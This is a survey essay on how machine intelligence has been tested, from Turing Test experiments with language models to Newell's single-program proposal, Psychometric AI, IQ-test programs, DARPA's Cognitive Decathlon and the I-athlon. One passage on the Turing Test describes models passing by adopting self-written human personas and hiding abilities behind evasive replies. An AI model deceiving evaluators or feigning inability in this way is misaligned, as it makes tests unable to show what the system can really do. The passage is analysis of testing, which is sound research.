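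Among Prolific judges, tripling the time lowered LLaMa's score from 65 percent to 56 and ELIZA's from 27 to 17. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are what we would expect if more time helps judges. Judges in the five-minute experiment also did better against LLaMa in longer games. But in the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, and Hager and colleagues found no consistent relation between transcript length and accuracy. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), an experiment with simulated group discussions, found no significant effect of length either. Ten extra minutes seem to help ordinary judges a little at most.

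Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted in *Cultural Competence in Context* that a model would fail a Turing Test in Finnish, which is scarce in training data and whose spoken form differs markedly from the written one. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. But every participant judged one game while answering questions in another, and the median judge asked only five questions, so each witness produced about as much dialogue as in a five-minute game in San Diego.

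The model, ChatGPT 5.2, passed. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could still be almost two-thirds, so the result is weaker evidence than the American experiments. The judges' mistakes are more informative. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and they were right in only two. The judges who relied on this cue knew Finnish well but had an outdated idea of how well a model could use it.

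UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that Bergen concluded from the San Diego results that models can appear human but are less able to work out what that requires. In the Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT to write its own persona prompt, and it described a casual young Finn who types quickly on a phone, hesitates and is sometimes inconsistent. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer, which may have helped the model. So a newer model could write most of its persona prompt itself, whereas Jones and Bergen had written the prompts for the older models.

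It is still unclear whether expert judges would do better. In the 2023 public test, people who knew more about language models caught GPT-4 more often. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of such knowledge, or of frequent chatbot use, in any of their three later groups. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked people to compare written answers to short stories about things like deception and irony. Frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers when told to find the machine, but no better when told to find the human. All of these studies compare ordinary people with one another. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would use a first round to identify the best judges and let only them face the machines. That would test Hayes and Ford's worry much better than a survey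 question about chatbot use.

Expertise in a subject may help a judge more than expertise in AI. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Speech is also harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgments of spoken dialogues involving nine speech systems, none of which passed.

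The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, has not announced a winner. The bet's two-hour interviews are eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longer games. The winner chooses a charity to receive the $20,000 stake (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of a pass under the bet's rules at 85 percent.

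### What the pass showed about generality

Models of the same period had obvious gaps. In 2024 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, told Communications of the ACM that the best programs solved about 30 percent of the puzzles in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), while people solved 80 percent. Each puzzle gives three examples of a pattern changing, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new case. Melanie Mitchell's group built a variant around simple concepts. In one puzzle, a yellow square on top of a blue square swaps places with it, a red circle and a green circle then do the same, and the solver has to swap a new pair. Such puzzles were easy for people but hard for machines. GPT-5 passed the fifteen-minute test but scored well below full marks on the ten abilities of the AGI score.

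One explanation is that the test was too easy as run. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes this criticism of an earlier result, arguing that the result showed only that developers can optimise a model for a very simple version of the test, at which people do badly. The three-party experiment was less simple, but it kept the lay judges and the small talk. An open conversation works as a battery of tests only if the judge tests a range of abilities, and in nearly nine games out of ten the judge asked no question about knowledge or reasoning.

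Better questions would not entirely solve this, because a candidate in an imitation test can decline to answer. If a judge had typed out one of Chollet's puzzles, "no idea lol" would have been a believable human reply. The instructions that ChatGPT wrote for itself in Finland allowed it to forget details, answer evasively and be unsure. A machine can therefore hide an inability by seeming unwilling to try, as long as it doesn't do so too often. In a battery that requires a pass on every part, the same reply would be a failure.

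Mitchell told Communications of the ACM that people have taken the test too literally, and that Turing meant the game as a way to think about what machine intelligence might look like, not as a well-defined exam. She also said in 2024 that language models had not passed. The three-party results have since made that claim out of date, at least for conversations of up to fifteen minutes, but they don't affect her criticism that people take the test too literally.

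The opposite reading is that the pass was real evidence and people discounted it once they had it. *RogueAI* (2026) observes that models now routinely pass in casual settings, yet few researchers treat this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. Programs had failed the test for decades, and people who argue that AGI has already arrived count the pass in their favour. Some of the discounting is fair, though. Hayes and Ford complained about unskilled judges in 1995, long before language models passed the test. French's prediction that only something that had lived a human life could pass has held up badly by comparison, although these judges did not ask his specially prepared questions.

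Jones and Bergen think the test now measures humanlikeness, of which intelligence is only one part. In 1950, weakness at mathematics or chess looked like the main obstacle to a machine passing for human. Computers have since become so good at such things that a model has to hide its knowledge to pass, and judges look for personality instead. Jones and Bergen still regard a pass as one kind of evidence of intelligence among others, and think the test complements benchmarks because its questions are not fixed in advance. They also deny that the model passed merely because its persona tricked the judges. They argue that a superficial fault can make a model fail, but superficial tricks alone cannot make it seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with.

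The test results support a narrower conclusion about ability. GPT-4.5 scored 36 percent without the persona and 73 percent with it, although its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that matches keywords. A low score is therefore very poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. A high score is better evidence, since ELIZA never came near one, but it shows only that a system can hold short, informal, mostly social conversations. That is a broader ability than playing chess, but the judges tested little else.

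## One program for a whole intelligence test: Newell and Psychometric AI

A judge who makes small talk with a machine for five minutes learns little about its memory or reasoning. A standard intelligence test is more systematic, because psychologists decide in advance which abilities it will cover. The best-known proposal for a single program that would take such a test is in Allen Newell's *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973). Newell was a pioneer of AI at Carnegie Mellon University, but he made the proposal to solve a problem in psychology.

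### Findings that would not add up

Newell's paper is a commentary on a symposium of experimental psychologists. He admired their experiments but could not see how they would add up to a science of the mind. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the way people's recall of an item depends on its place in a list. He also listed 24 either-or questions that they used to try to explain these phenomena, including nature versus nurture. He thought psychologists were playing twenty questions with nature and that the answers never settled anything. One finding, about how people report sounds that reach both ears at once, had led to hundreds of papers in 18 years, and the journal *Science* had just published another explanation of it.

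Newell partly blamed people's flexibility. The same person can do a task by very different methods, depending on their goals, their knowledge and small details of the task. A psychologist who studies one task at a time can therefore always explain the results by suggesting a new method. This is harder with a model that has to cover many tasks, because an assumption that makes it fit one task may produce wrong predictions on another.

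Newell offered three remedies, which psychologists could combine. The first was to build complete models that carry out the experimental task, including the rules that decide which mental step comes next. The second was to study all of a single complex task, such as chess, so that every experiment had to fit with the others. The third, "One Program for Many Tasks", kept the many small experiments but required one system to perform them all. That system would have to take the instructions for each task as well as carry it out. Newell insisted that it "must truly be a single system", since otherwise it would not integrate anything. As an alternative to the experimenters' tasks, he suggested a single program that would take a standard battery of human intelligence tests, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) or the Stanford-Binet.

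The program must read the instructions itself, because if a programmer reads them and then starts the right routine, the programmer has done part of the test.

Newell set no pass mark, and he did not say that a program that could take the WAIS would be intelligent. He answered the objection that chess leaves out many important mental activities by saying that no task is universal and that completeness could come later. He would presumably have found a program that made the same mistakes as people, for the same reasons, more useful than one that got every answer right by methods people don't use.

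### From a remedy to a definition

Thirty years later, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed that AI should consist largely of building machines that do well on psychologists' tests, an approach they called Psychometric AI. Their paper does not mention Newell, but Bringsjord (2011), in *Psychometric artificial intelligence*, presents the approach as Newell's third remedy, which he says most people had forgotten or ignored. The two projects had different purposes. Newell wanted a program that would constrain theories about people, whereas Bringsjord and Schimanski say that their robot was not meant to simulate human thinking.

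In Bringsjord and Schimanski's first formulation, an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at every established and validated intelligence test. A single system must therefore take a broad range of tests and excel at every part. Taken literally, this would deny intelligence to most people, who do not excel at every test. Bringsjord and Schimanski rejected the formulation for a different reason, that even broad intelligence tests cover only part of what human minds can do. For example, a brilliant musician may get poor marks on academic tests.

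Their richer version describes Psychometric AI as the field that tries to build systems that perform at least solidly on every validated test of intelligence or *any other mental ability*, now including tests of mechanical ability and of artistic and literary creativity. In one of their examples, people list unusual uses for tin cans, and professional markers score the lists by fixed criteria. The new version covers more tests than the first but requires only solid performance. It also defines a field of research, whereas the first version defined an intelligent agent, so anyone using it to judge whether a given machine is intelligent has to turn it back into a claim about agents.

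Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein had argued in 1987 that an IQ test could not settle that question. They said that nobody could explain a new task to the machine in ordinary language, so someone would have to prepare it for each one. Bringsjord and Schimanski reply that this applies only to narrow tests, such as a set of geometric analogies. The WAIS, by contrast, has a part called Comprehension, with questions such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic. This partly answers the objection, but a machine might answer the question about tyres and still need a programmer to set it up for the next part. Newell rules this out by requiring the system to take its own instructions, while the Psychometric AI definition has no such requirement.

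Bringsjord and Schimanski also answer five objections to their approach:

- Some readers will find it idiosyncratic. They reply that it generalises Turing's idea of replacing a vague question with a test that gives a clear verdict.
- The Turing Test, or Harnad's robotic version of it, might seem to cover everything already. They reply that both were hopelessly ambitious goals for engineers. At a conference in 2000, no program conversed better than a toddler. Separate tests provide goals within reach, and psychologists have validated them.
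- AI has useful applications to build. They reply that a machine able to pass the tests would have the abilities that the applications need.
- The approach might suit only AI based on logic. They reply that some tests require fast physical manipulation, which their robot does without formal reasoning.
- Plenty of AI researchers never use such tests. They reply that anyone with an ambitious goal will end up dividing it into modules and testing each, while a modest application is itself a miniature test.

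The last reply makes the claim about what AI researchers do almost impossible to refute, because every project counts as some kind of testing. The reply also shows how far the approach had moved from Newell's. Bringsjord and Schimanski recommend "divide and conquer" and expect developers to build a separate sub-agent for each module. Newell wanted one program because researchers had divided the mind into pieces and could not put it back together. A team could follow the 2003 advice for years and produce excellent specialized programs without combining them into a general one.

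### A robot with a set of blocks

The robot, PERI (Psychometric Experimental Robotic Intelligence), had a jointed arm, a two-finger gripper, a black-and-white camera and speech software. Its makers wanted it to "crack" the WAIS one part at a time, and by 2003 it had mastered Block Design, in which the test-taker arranges blocks to match a pattern.

PERI first recorded the colours and dimensions of the available blocks. Given a target picture, it treated the picture as one piece, then as two, then three, until every piece matched a block. It then found an unused block for each piece, turned it the right way round and put it in place. For any pattern the blocks could form, PERI found the solution in under a second of computing time and then built it.

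For legal reasons, Bringsjord and Schimanski could not print the real WAIS items, so they described a harder commercial puzzle. It has four cubes with 24 different faces in three colours, and wherever two cubes touch, the colours along the edges must match. PERI solved the hardest arrangement in seconds, whereas a clever person might need several minutes to half an hour. This is good evidence that PERI can solve block puzzles, but its method would be useless for the question about tyres.

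The next target was Picture Arrangement, in which people put jumbled pictures in order to tell a story. Schimanski (2006) wrote a doctoral thesis on this task, *Psychometric AI and story arrangement*, and researchers were still trying new methods for it in 2011. That year, Bringsjord introduced a journal issue on Psychometric AI in which one system attempted part of a mechanical comprehension test, another arranged stories, and a third handled word analogies well enough to perform impressively on seven human tests. Different teams had built these systems, and the field still had no single system for all the tests. Bringsjord wrote that researchers were still trying to start the comprehensive programme.

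### Average marks from 960 lines of code

The year PERI appeared, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described a program of about 960 lines of code in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. Pritika Sanghi wrote it as an undergraduate project in a quarter of a semester. The program looked for keywords, such as "number" and "sequence", to identify the type of question. For a number series, it then tried standard rules, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant or adding the previous two numbers. For questions about word fragments, it searched a list of 25,143 words. Given "wi" and "nt", for example, it might find "se", which completes "wise" and begins "sent".

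Sanghi and Dowe compared its scores with the human averages that came with each test.

| Test | Program's score | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck 1 | 107.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 2 | 107.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 3 | 101 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 4 | 103.25 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 5 | 107.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 6 | 95 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 7 | 112.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 8 | 110 | 90–110 |
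| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| A Norwegian website's test | 60 | 100 |

The program's mean score across the twelve tests is 96.27, but the psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of them. If his eight tests count as one, the mean falls to about 83. The program did well on questions about numbers, patterns and logic, and badly on those that required general knowledge and language.

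None of the twelve was the WAIS or the Stanford-Binet, and the program could not attempt all the questions even on these tests. It had no method for six of the nine common question types that Sanghi and Dowe list: number matrices, directions, comparisons (such as who is tallest), pictures, codes and finding the odd one out. According to the 2003 paper, it also could not fill a gap in the middle of a sequence, though Dowe later included this among its abilities. When it could not attempt a question with n options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a mark, the average score for blind guessing. They also retyped most of the questions in a form that the program could read, so it fell well short of Newell's demand that the system take its own instructions.

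Sanghi and Dowe thought the program succeeded because administering an IQ test takes so little intelligence. The questions are fixed, and nobody follows up on the answers. A judge in Turing's game can base each question on the last reply, as the examiner does in Turing's sample exchange about Mr Pickwick.

### About thirty programs, mostly for one kind of question

Most other programs that took intelligence tests were narrower than Sanghi's. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2017), in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, surveyed about thirty, from a 1960s program for geometric analogies to Spaun, a simulated brain with 2.5 million neurons. Half had appeared since 2011. According to the survey, "very few" dealt with more than one kind of test, though it gives no exact count.

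One exception was gErl, a learning system that solved letter series, odd-one-out problems and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a grid of shapes. *On the definition of a general learning system with user-defined operators* (2013) describes gErl and emphasizes the use of the same system throughout. As the title indicates, though, users define some of gErl's operations, so they may still have to prepare it for each kind of problem.

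*Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) reports that researchers still mostly gave AI systems single-format tests, or one part of a battery, because the systems needed a clearly defined format. Specialisation also made the usual comparisons with people misleading. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call it unfair to compare people, who are general-purpose systems, with a program that can solve only one kind of problem, even when the problem comes from an intelligence test.

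### The case against IQ tests for machines

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, a psychologist who edited the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to let psychologists test their machines. The journal's editorial board and other experts would put together a unique battery of tests and give the computer a real IQ score. Programmers would know the types of test in advance at the first level of the challenge but not at the second, and only a computer that passed the second could count as truly intelligent.

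Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi's program had already shown what was wrong with the idea. They agreed with Detterman that IQ tests were better measures of machine intelligence than chess or quiz shows. But psychologists have spent a century refining these tests for people, and they take for granted many abilities that nearly all people share. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, identify one such assumption, that the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose algorithms for common IQ questions. This is true of every human and even of apes, but a computer might be just such a collection and nearly useless at anything else.

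The scoring raises further problems. An IQ of 100 means average for a human population, and there is no comparable population of machines. Psychologists call a question difficult if few people can answer it, but a programmer can build a machine that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right. Completing a series is closely related to the general factor in people, yet Sanghi's short program could do it. Reading distorted letters probably has little to do with the general factor, yet in 2012 it still defeated most machines. (The technical name for what is missing here is measurement invariance, which means that a score has the same meaning in both groups.)

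A broader battery would distinguish people from the program only temporarily. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede that Detterman's experts could easily find tests that average people would pass and the program would fail, but programmers would then improve the program, and the experts would have to look for new tests. Websites have had to keep changing the distorted letters they use to keep out bots for the same reason. Those letters separate people from current software, but nobody thinks they measure intelligence.

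### Whether a broader battery answers it

The reply succeeds against Sanghi's program. If the rule had required a score of at least 90 on every test, the program would have failed three of the twelve. It came close to the human average only because its good scores compensated for its bad ones. The WAIS would also have excluded it, since it could not explain why tyres are made of rubber or pick up a block. So the program is strong evidence against using average IQ scores to measure machine intelligence, but much weaker evidence against requiring a pass on every part.

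A bundle of specialists is harder to exclude. Besold (2014), in *A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI*, points out that only finitely many intelligence tests are accepted at any time, so engineers could build a module for each and a selector to choose between them. The richer definition has the same weakness if it refers to the tests available at a given time, as Besold thinks it must. Adding tests then makes the bundle harder to build without making it more general.

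How much more work this takes depends on the test, however. Most number series in IQ tests follow a few rules, which a student could write down in weeks. Nobody could write down an answer to every question like the one about tyres, so a module for those questions would need wide knowledge. Adding one open-ended part to a test may therefore exclude more specialist programs than adding ten more puzzles.

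Unfamiliar tests should help too, because programmers cannot prepare a module for them. Bringsjord and Schimanski said they wanted PERI to handle validated tests it had never seen, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend programs that generate new problems and combine old ones. But novelty does not fully solve the problem either. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the C-test, an earlier attempt at a more principled test, whose questions are sequences. The difficulty of each sequence depends on the length of the shortest program that generates it, and people's scores correlated strongly with their IQ scores. Sanghi's program did slightly better than people on this test too. In later trials, simple algorithms could beat people even on a varied set of randomly generated tasks they had not seen before.

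The comparison with distorted letters is a weaker objection than it seems, since it applies only to a battery whose designers choose tests because machines fail them. Newell's examples were existing tests that psychologists had designed to measure people, without regard to what computers could do. Designers of a new battery, such as the Cognitive Decathlon of 2007, can likewise choose which abilities to test before they see any machine's results. They can then change the questions to stop programmers from preparing for them, and still measure the same abilities.

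Each test added to a battery gives an intelligent test-taker another way to fail. *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) notes that Stephen Hawking would have scored poorly on some of the tests that Psychometric AI includes. For example, he was paralysed and could not have moved the blocks in the task that is PERI's speciality. Besold and colleagues doubt that making a battery larger or smaller can ever make passing it both necessary and sufficient for machine intelligence. Hawking's case supports their doubt about necessity, and it is an equally strong objection to requiring a pass on Harnad's robotic test. Testers could let Hawking direct somebody else's hands, but they would then be testing spatial reasoning without manipulation, and would have to decide which of the two they had wanted to measure.

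Language models have since removed one old obstacle, since they do not need a new module for each kind of question. They can take written instructions for many kinds of task, which is much of what Newell asked for. But *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines, because the training data contain many similar tests and memorising these would be enough for a high score. Practice is a smaller problem with people, who improve only to a limited extent, as Besold and colleagues report. The argument is strongest for published tests and weaker for new questions that a model cannot have memorised. Bringsjord and Schimanski could not print the WAIS items because they are kept secret. This secrecy makes exact copies less likely to turn up in training data, but close imitations, like the ones they printed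 instead, can still appear there.

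## The Cognitive Decathlon: a battery designed to replace the Turing Test

Newell and Bringsjord both borrowed tests that psychologists had written for people. In 2005 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), a programme that called for a battery written for machines. BICA paid neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists to design software organised like the human brain. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) quotes DARPA's complaint that engineers could write specialised software for almost any well-defined problem, but that these systems still lacked people's general, flexible ability to learn.

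People in the programme disagreed about how ambitious its goal was. In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, Randall O'Reilly, who led one of the teams, gives the long-term goal as "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". David Gunning, who managed the programme for DARPA, says in the same article that the goal was software that would be very good at particular applications and could apply what it learned to similar situations, not a general computer that thinks like a human. Shane Mueller, a psychologist at the firm Klein Associates, designed the programme's tests with three colleagues, who joined him in first describing them in 2007.

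### Domain, target and closeness of match

Mueller (2008), in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, reduces the Turing Test to a general requirement that a machine's behaviour in some domain be indistinguishable from human behaviour. A tester can make each part of this requirement easier or harder. The domain can be anything from one task to everything a body can do, as in Harnad's levels. The machine may have to match a lower animal, another mammal, a child, a typical adult or an expert. "Indistinguishable" can mean any of five grades of match, which the table applies to a task from the battery in which the agent has to visit several lights in a room.

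| Grade | What the machine has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Accomplish what the target accomplishes | It reaches every light |
| Domination | Do better than the target | It takes shorter routes than people do |
| Resemblance | Reproduce the main patterns in people's results, including their typical faults | Its routes are slightly too long, as people's are |
| Verisimilitude | Produce results that nobody could pick out from a set of people's | Its routes do not stand out among those of twenty people |
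| Distributional match | Reproduce the whole spread of people's results | Over many runs, it produces the same mix of good and bad routes as a crowd |

The grades don't form a single ranking, since a machine that outperforms people at a task cannot also resemble them at it. Mueller grants that demanding verisimilitude is controversial, because outperforming a person might well be a sign of intelligence. But he thinks a close match is sometimes useful. A machine that plays a teammate or an enemy in a training exercise, or predicts what people will do, should fail where a person would. BICA was also funding machines organised like a brain, and human-like errors are evidence of that organisation.

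None of this has much to do with general intelligence. A machine that always took the shortest route would be no less intelligent, so competence is the grade that matters here, although Turing's game requires something closer to verisimilitude.

The analysis also shows how a test can cover more than the Turing Test and still be easier. Requiring a robot to match an adult in both conversation and action would be harder than testing conversation alone, and in 2008 no machine was close to passing even the conversation test. Mueller kept the wide domain but lowered the other two requirements. The target became a two-year-old child, and the agent had to show competence first and resemblance later. He thought a single agent could do this within five years.

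### The tasks

According to the developmental checklist that Mueller used, a typical two-year-old can say at least 50 words, build towers and find hidden objects. The battery has 23 tasks (Mueller says "roughly 20") in six groups:

- recognising objects and events, for example when an object has been rotated
- searching and finding a way around
- using the hands, including copying an instructor and learning to work an unfamiliar device
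- remembering particular scenes and learning categories
- learning what nouns, adjectives, prepositions and verbs refer to
- controlling eye movements and reaching for things

The agent would be either a robot or a figure in a photorealistic virtual world. The toddler was only an approximate target. One of the search tasks closely resembles the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists devised to study adults with brain damage.

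In the visual search task, the agent looks at a scene with several objects and reports whether a familiar target light is among them. It has to answer correctly, but it should also search in the two ways people do. People notice a red light among green ones almost at once, however many green ones there are. If the target's colour doesn't stand out, they have to check the objects deliberately, which takes longer when there are more of them. A program that examined every pixel in a fixed order would answer correctly, but it would not resemble a person because it would take equally long on both kinds of scene.

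The route task is a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which the solver looks for the shortest path through a set of points. The agent hears "Find the targets" and has to visit every light. Each light goes out when the agent reaches it, so the agent doesn't have to remember where it has been. The main criterion is whether it reaches them all. The secondary criterion is how closely it resembles people, whose routes are about 5 percent longer than the shortest possible and whose solution times rise roughly in proportion to the number of targets. The solution time of a program that compared every possible order would rise much faster, because ten lights can be visited in 3.6 million orders and twenty in 2.4 × 10¹⁸. At a billion orders a second, twenty lights would take 77 years.

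Mueller infers that people solve the problem in a fundamentally different way from traditional AI, probably by relying on their visual system. That may be true, but programmers have methods that find nearly shortest routes more quickly than checking every order. Mueller later acknowledged, in PEBL Blog's *overview of some of new tests in pebl* (2014), that algorithms tend to find better routes than people, although the time they take grows faster. A small route-finding program could therefore reach every light without having any other ability, and with some tuning it could probably resemble a person on this task.

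### Keeping out a bundle of specialists

Mueller wanted to prevent a team from passing all 23 tasks by switching between special-purpose models "cobbled together into a single meta-model". He regarded flexibility as a hallmark of human thinking, so he wanted "a single flexible system" instead.

The 23 tasks could not enforce this, because they were deliberately small. They served as intermediate steps and allowed detailed comparisons with human data. Mueller's team therefore added challenge scenarios, complex problems that required many skills at once. In many of them, the agent would have to find an efficient path between several places in a room, recognise what it found there and remember it. A switch that ran one specialist at a time would fail, because no specialist could finish a scenario alone.

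A set of specialists that passed information to one another might still succeed. Mueller accepted modules and hoped to encourage reusable ones, but he wanted to exclude parts that could not work together. It's not obvious when a well-coordinated set of modules counts as a single system.

His second safeguard was that agents should learn their skills rather than have them programmed in. In the category task, an instructor shows the agent some objects and names them, then holds up a new one and asks, "Is this a DAX?" Nobody could have programmed the answer beforehand, because the category doesn't exist until the test begins. This protects well against stored answers, though a team could still build a program that learned categories and nothing else.

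Mueller's team also planned biological checks on whether the software computed things the way a brain does, meant to catch ordinary AI programs whose parts had merely been labelled with the names of brain regions. *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (2008), by another BICA team at George Mason University, gives a more general reason for looking inside the machine. An architecture might remember ready-made solutions to a limited set of tests but be "clueless in general". This is a practical version of Block's objection that behaviour alone doesn't establish intelligence. But resembling a brain is too strict a requirement for general intelligence, since it would exclude a capable, well-integrated machine that worked differently.

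### The test that no agent took

DARPA did not fund the later phases of BICA, so no agent ever took the Cognitive Decathlon. Coughlin (2007) reported in the Star-Ledger's *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* that the agency had set aside about $9.5 million for the first phase, which produced only designs. Building and testing the software in the second phase would have cost $50 million to $100 million over five years. A DARPA spokeswoman blamed "changing priorities". O'Reilly conceded to Coughlin that progress would have been hard to measure. One idea had been to train the software on one video game and then grade it on a new one.

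It is therefore unknown whether the challenge scenarios would have excluded bundles of specialist systems, or whether a toddler's skills were achievable in five years.

Part of the battery survived as software for testing people. Mueller (2010) explains in *The Cognitive Decathlon* that DARPA cancelled the programme before his team could implement the tests, and that he later made many of them available in the Psychology Experiment Building Language (PEBL), a free program for running experiments. In *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon*, Mueller (2010) writes that he concentrated on tasks in which people perform differently from common AI methods, because the differences can reveal how the human mind is organised. This is a sensible way to test how closely a program resembles a person, but it works poorly as a test of breadth because it leaves out any ability that people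 and programs exercise in the same way.

The PEBL route task shows how precisely such a test can be scored. A person clicks on 10, 20 or 30 points in any order, without going back, and the software divides the length of the path by the length of the shortest one. A path 5 percent longer than the shortest scores 1.05. In Mueller, Perelman and colleagues (2015), *Development of the PEBL Traveling Salesman Problem Computerized Testbed*, people who took a five-minute set of these problems twice got fairly consistent scores (a correlation of 0.75). Turing Test judges have no comparable measure, although this one covers only one narrow skill.

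### What the battery left out

The year after BICA's cancellation became public, Simpson and Twardy (2008), in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, checked the 23 tasks against CHC theory. They accepted that Sanghi's short program had discredited the IQ tests it took, but they thought the problem was that those tests covered too few of CHC's ten broad abilities. They wanted a battery with at least two different tests for each of the ten. Counting the abilities they assign to each task gives the following totals.

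| Broad ability | Tasks that use it, out of 23 | Did they want more tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 14 | No |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | 11 | No |
| Short-term memory | 6, and perhaps 2 more | No |
| Acquired knowledge | 5 | No |
| Processing speed | 4 | Yes |
| Fluid reasoning | 2 | Yes |
| Auditory processing | All, if the instructions are spoken | No |
| Reading and writing | 0 | Yes |
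| Quantitative knowledge | 0 | Yes |
| Speed of reaction and decision | 0 | Yes |

Simpson and Twardy assigned these labels by their own judgment, without giving anyone the tests. Two of the gaps exist because the battery targets the abilities of two-year-olds, who cannot read or do arithmetic. The weak coverage of fluid reasoning is more serious, because reasoning about new problems is close to what most people mean by general intelligence. Simpson and Twardy also thought this gap was the hardest to fill. CHC theory has its own gap: it doesn't cover control of the hands or eyes, which seven of the tasks involve, so a battery built on CHC alone would leave out much of what a robot has to do.

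To fill some of the gaps, Simpson and Twardy turned to the Armory, a set of computerised tests that the company NTI had developed to assess people for particular jobs. They warned that these tests would not be enough on their own, because a system could pass them with a collection of subroutines, each optimised for one test. In the Armory's continuous memory test, for example, numbers appear one after another, and the test-taker has to say whether a probe matches the one shown a fixed number of places back. This is a strain for people but would be easy for a special-purpose program.

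Simpson and Twardy's remedies are only partly convincing. One is to make the test-taker switch between two tests at irregular intervals while also watching a dial. This is hard for people, who must remember one set of rules while using another, but a computer can easily store the state of one task while it runs the next. A better remedy is to make the agent read the instructions. Simpson and Twardy suspect that understanding them may be harder than taking the test, and they want to exclude agents that already know the task. They also consider barring some kinds of system outright, unless a system that cheats on one test can be relied on to fail another. A second test would stop a program built only for the first, but not a program with a separate subroutine for each.

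### Adding up the events

Simpson and Twardy trace the idea of a cognitive decathlon to the early 1990s, when the AI researcher Steven Vere proposed one to encourage work on integrated systems. Contestants would compete with other all-round systems for the highest cumulative score, and would not have to beat a specialist at its own event. Cumulative scoring rewards partial progress, which Turing's test doesn't, and puts narrow specialists at a large disadvantage. If each of 23 events is worth 100 points, a perfect chess program that can do nothing else scores 100, while a system that gets half marks on everything scores 1,150.

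But a total, like an average, lets high scores make up for low ones, so a contestant could fail one event completely and still win. An Olympic decathlete who clears no height in the pole vault, for example, gets zero for that event but can still continue. Mueller's version is closer to requiring a pass on every part, because he wanted one agent to accomplish the whole set. However, his 2008 paper gives criteria for individual tasks but no rule for combining them.

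The George Mason team also proposed a cumulative score, with weights calculated the way psychologists calculate the general factor. Those weights depend on how scores vary across many test-takers. Only eight teams took part in BICA's first phase, so any weights would have been very unreliable. Adding or removing one architecture could have changed the ranking of the rest.

### The I-athlon

Interest in replacing the Turing Test revived after the publicity about Eugene Goostman. Nautilus' *Goodbye, Turing Test; Bring on the Turing Decathlon* describes a 2015 workshop where about 50 researchers sketched several successors, including one in which a robot helps a person assemble furniture. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested that machines might one day compete in a combined "Turing Decathlon".

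Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016), in *I-athlon*, worked out a proposal of this kind. All three were at IBM, and Campbell had helped to build Deep Blue. They set five requirements for a test:

- It should reward rational behaviour, whether or not it is humanlike.
- It should cover several dimensions of intelligence.
- Computers should run as much of it as possible.
- The scoring should be as objective as possible.
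- It should measure gradual progress.

The paper describes 21 candidate events, among them understanding video, planning, translation, common-sense physics, collaboration and imagination. In a video event, the system would receive the shuffled frames of a film and put them back in order. A computer could make this harder by adding noise and score it by the fraction of frames in the right place. In a planning event, the system would build a tower of a certain height with as few blocks as possible, perhaps in wind or during an earthquake.

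Every event uses the same five levels. The first four correspond to levels of human proficiency, which the organisers would establish by testing large numbers of people, and the fifth is superhuman. The total matters more than the score on any one event, as in Vere's proposal, and specialists may enter alongside general systems. Adams and colleagues don't specify a formula for the total. If it simply added the levels, a system at level five on 14 events that scored nothing on the other seven would have 70 points, more than the 63 for a system at level three on all 21. The superhuman level makes it easier to offset low scores, because a system can earn extra credit on the events it is already good at.

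Adams and colleagues recognised that a bundle of specialist programs, which they call a "switch system", could pass a battery of tests, so they propose that each event test a few dimensions together. This would work if teams didn't know the combinations in advance, because 21 dimensions give 210 possible pairs and 1,330 possible groups of three, too many for most teams to prepare for separately. But the I-athlon has a published list of events, so a team can build one program for each event, however many dimensions it combines. Automatically generating endless new questions makes memorised answers useless, but a team that knows how the generator works can still practise on as many questions of the same type as it likes.

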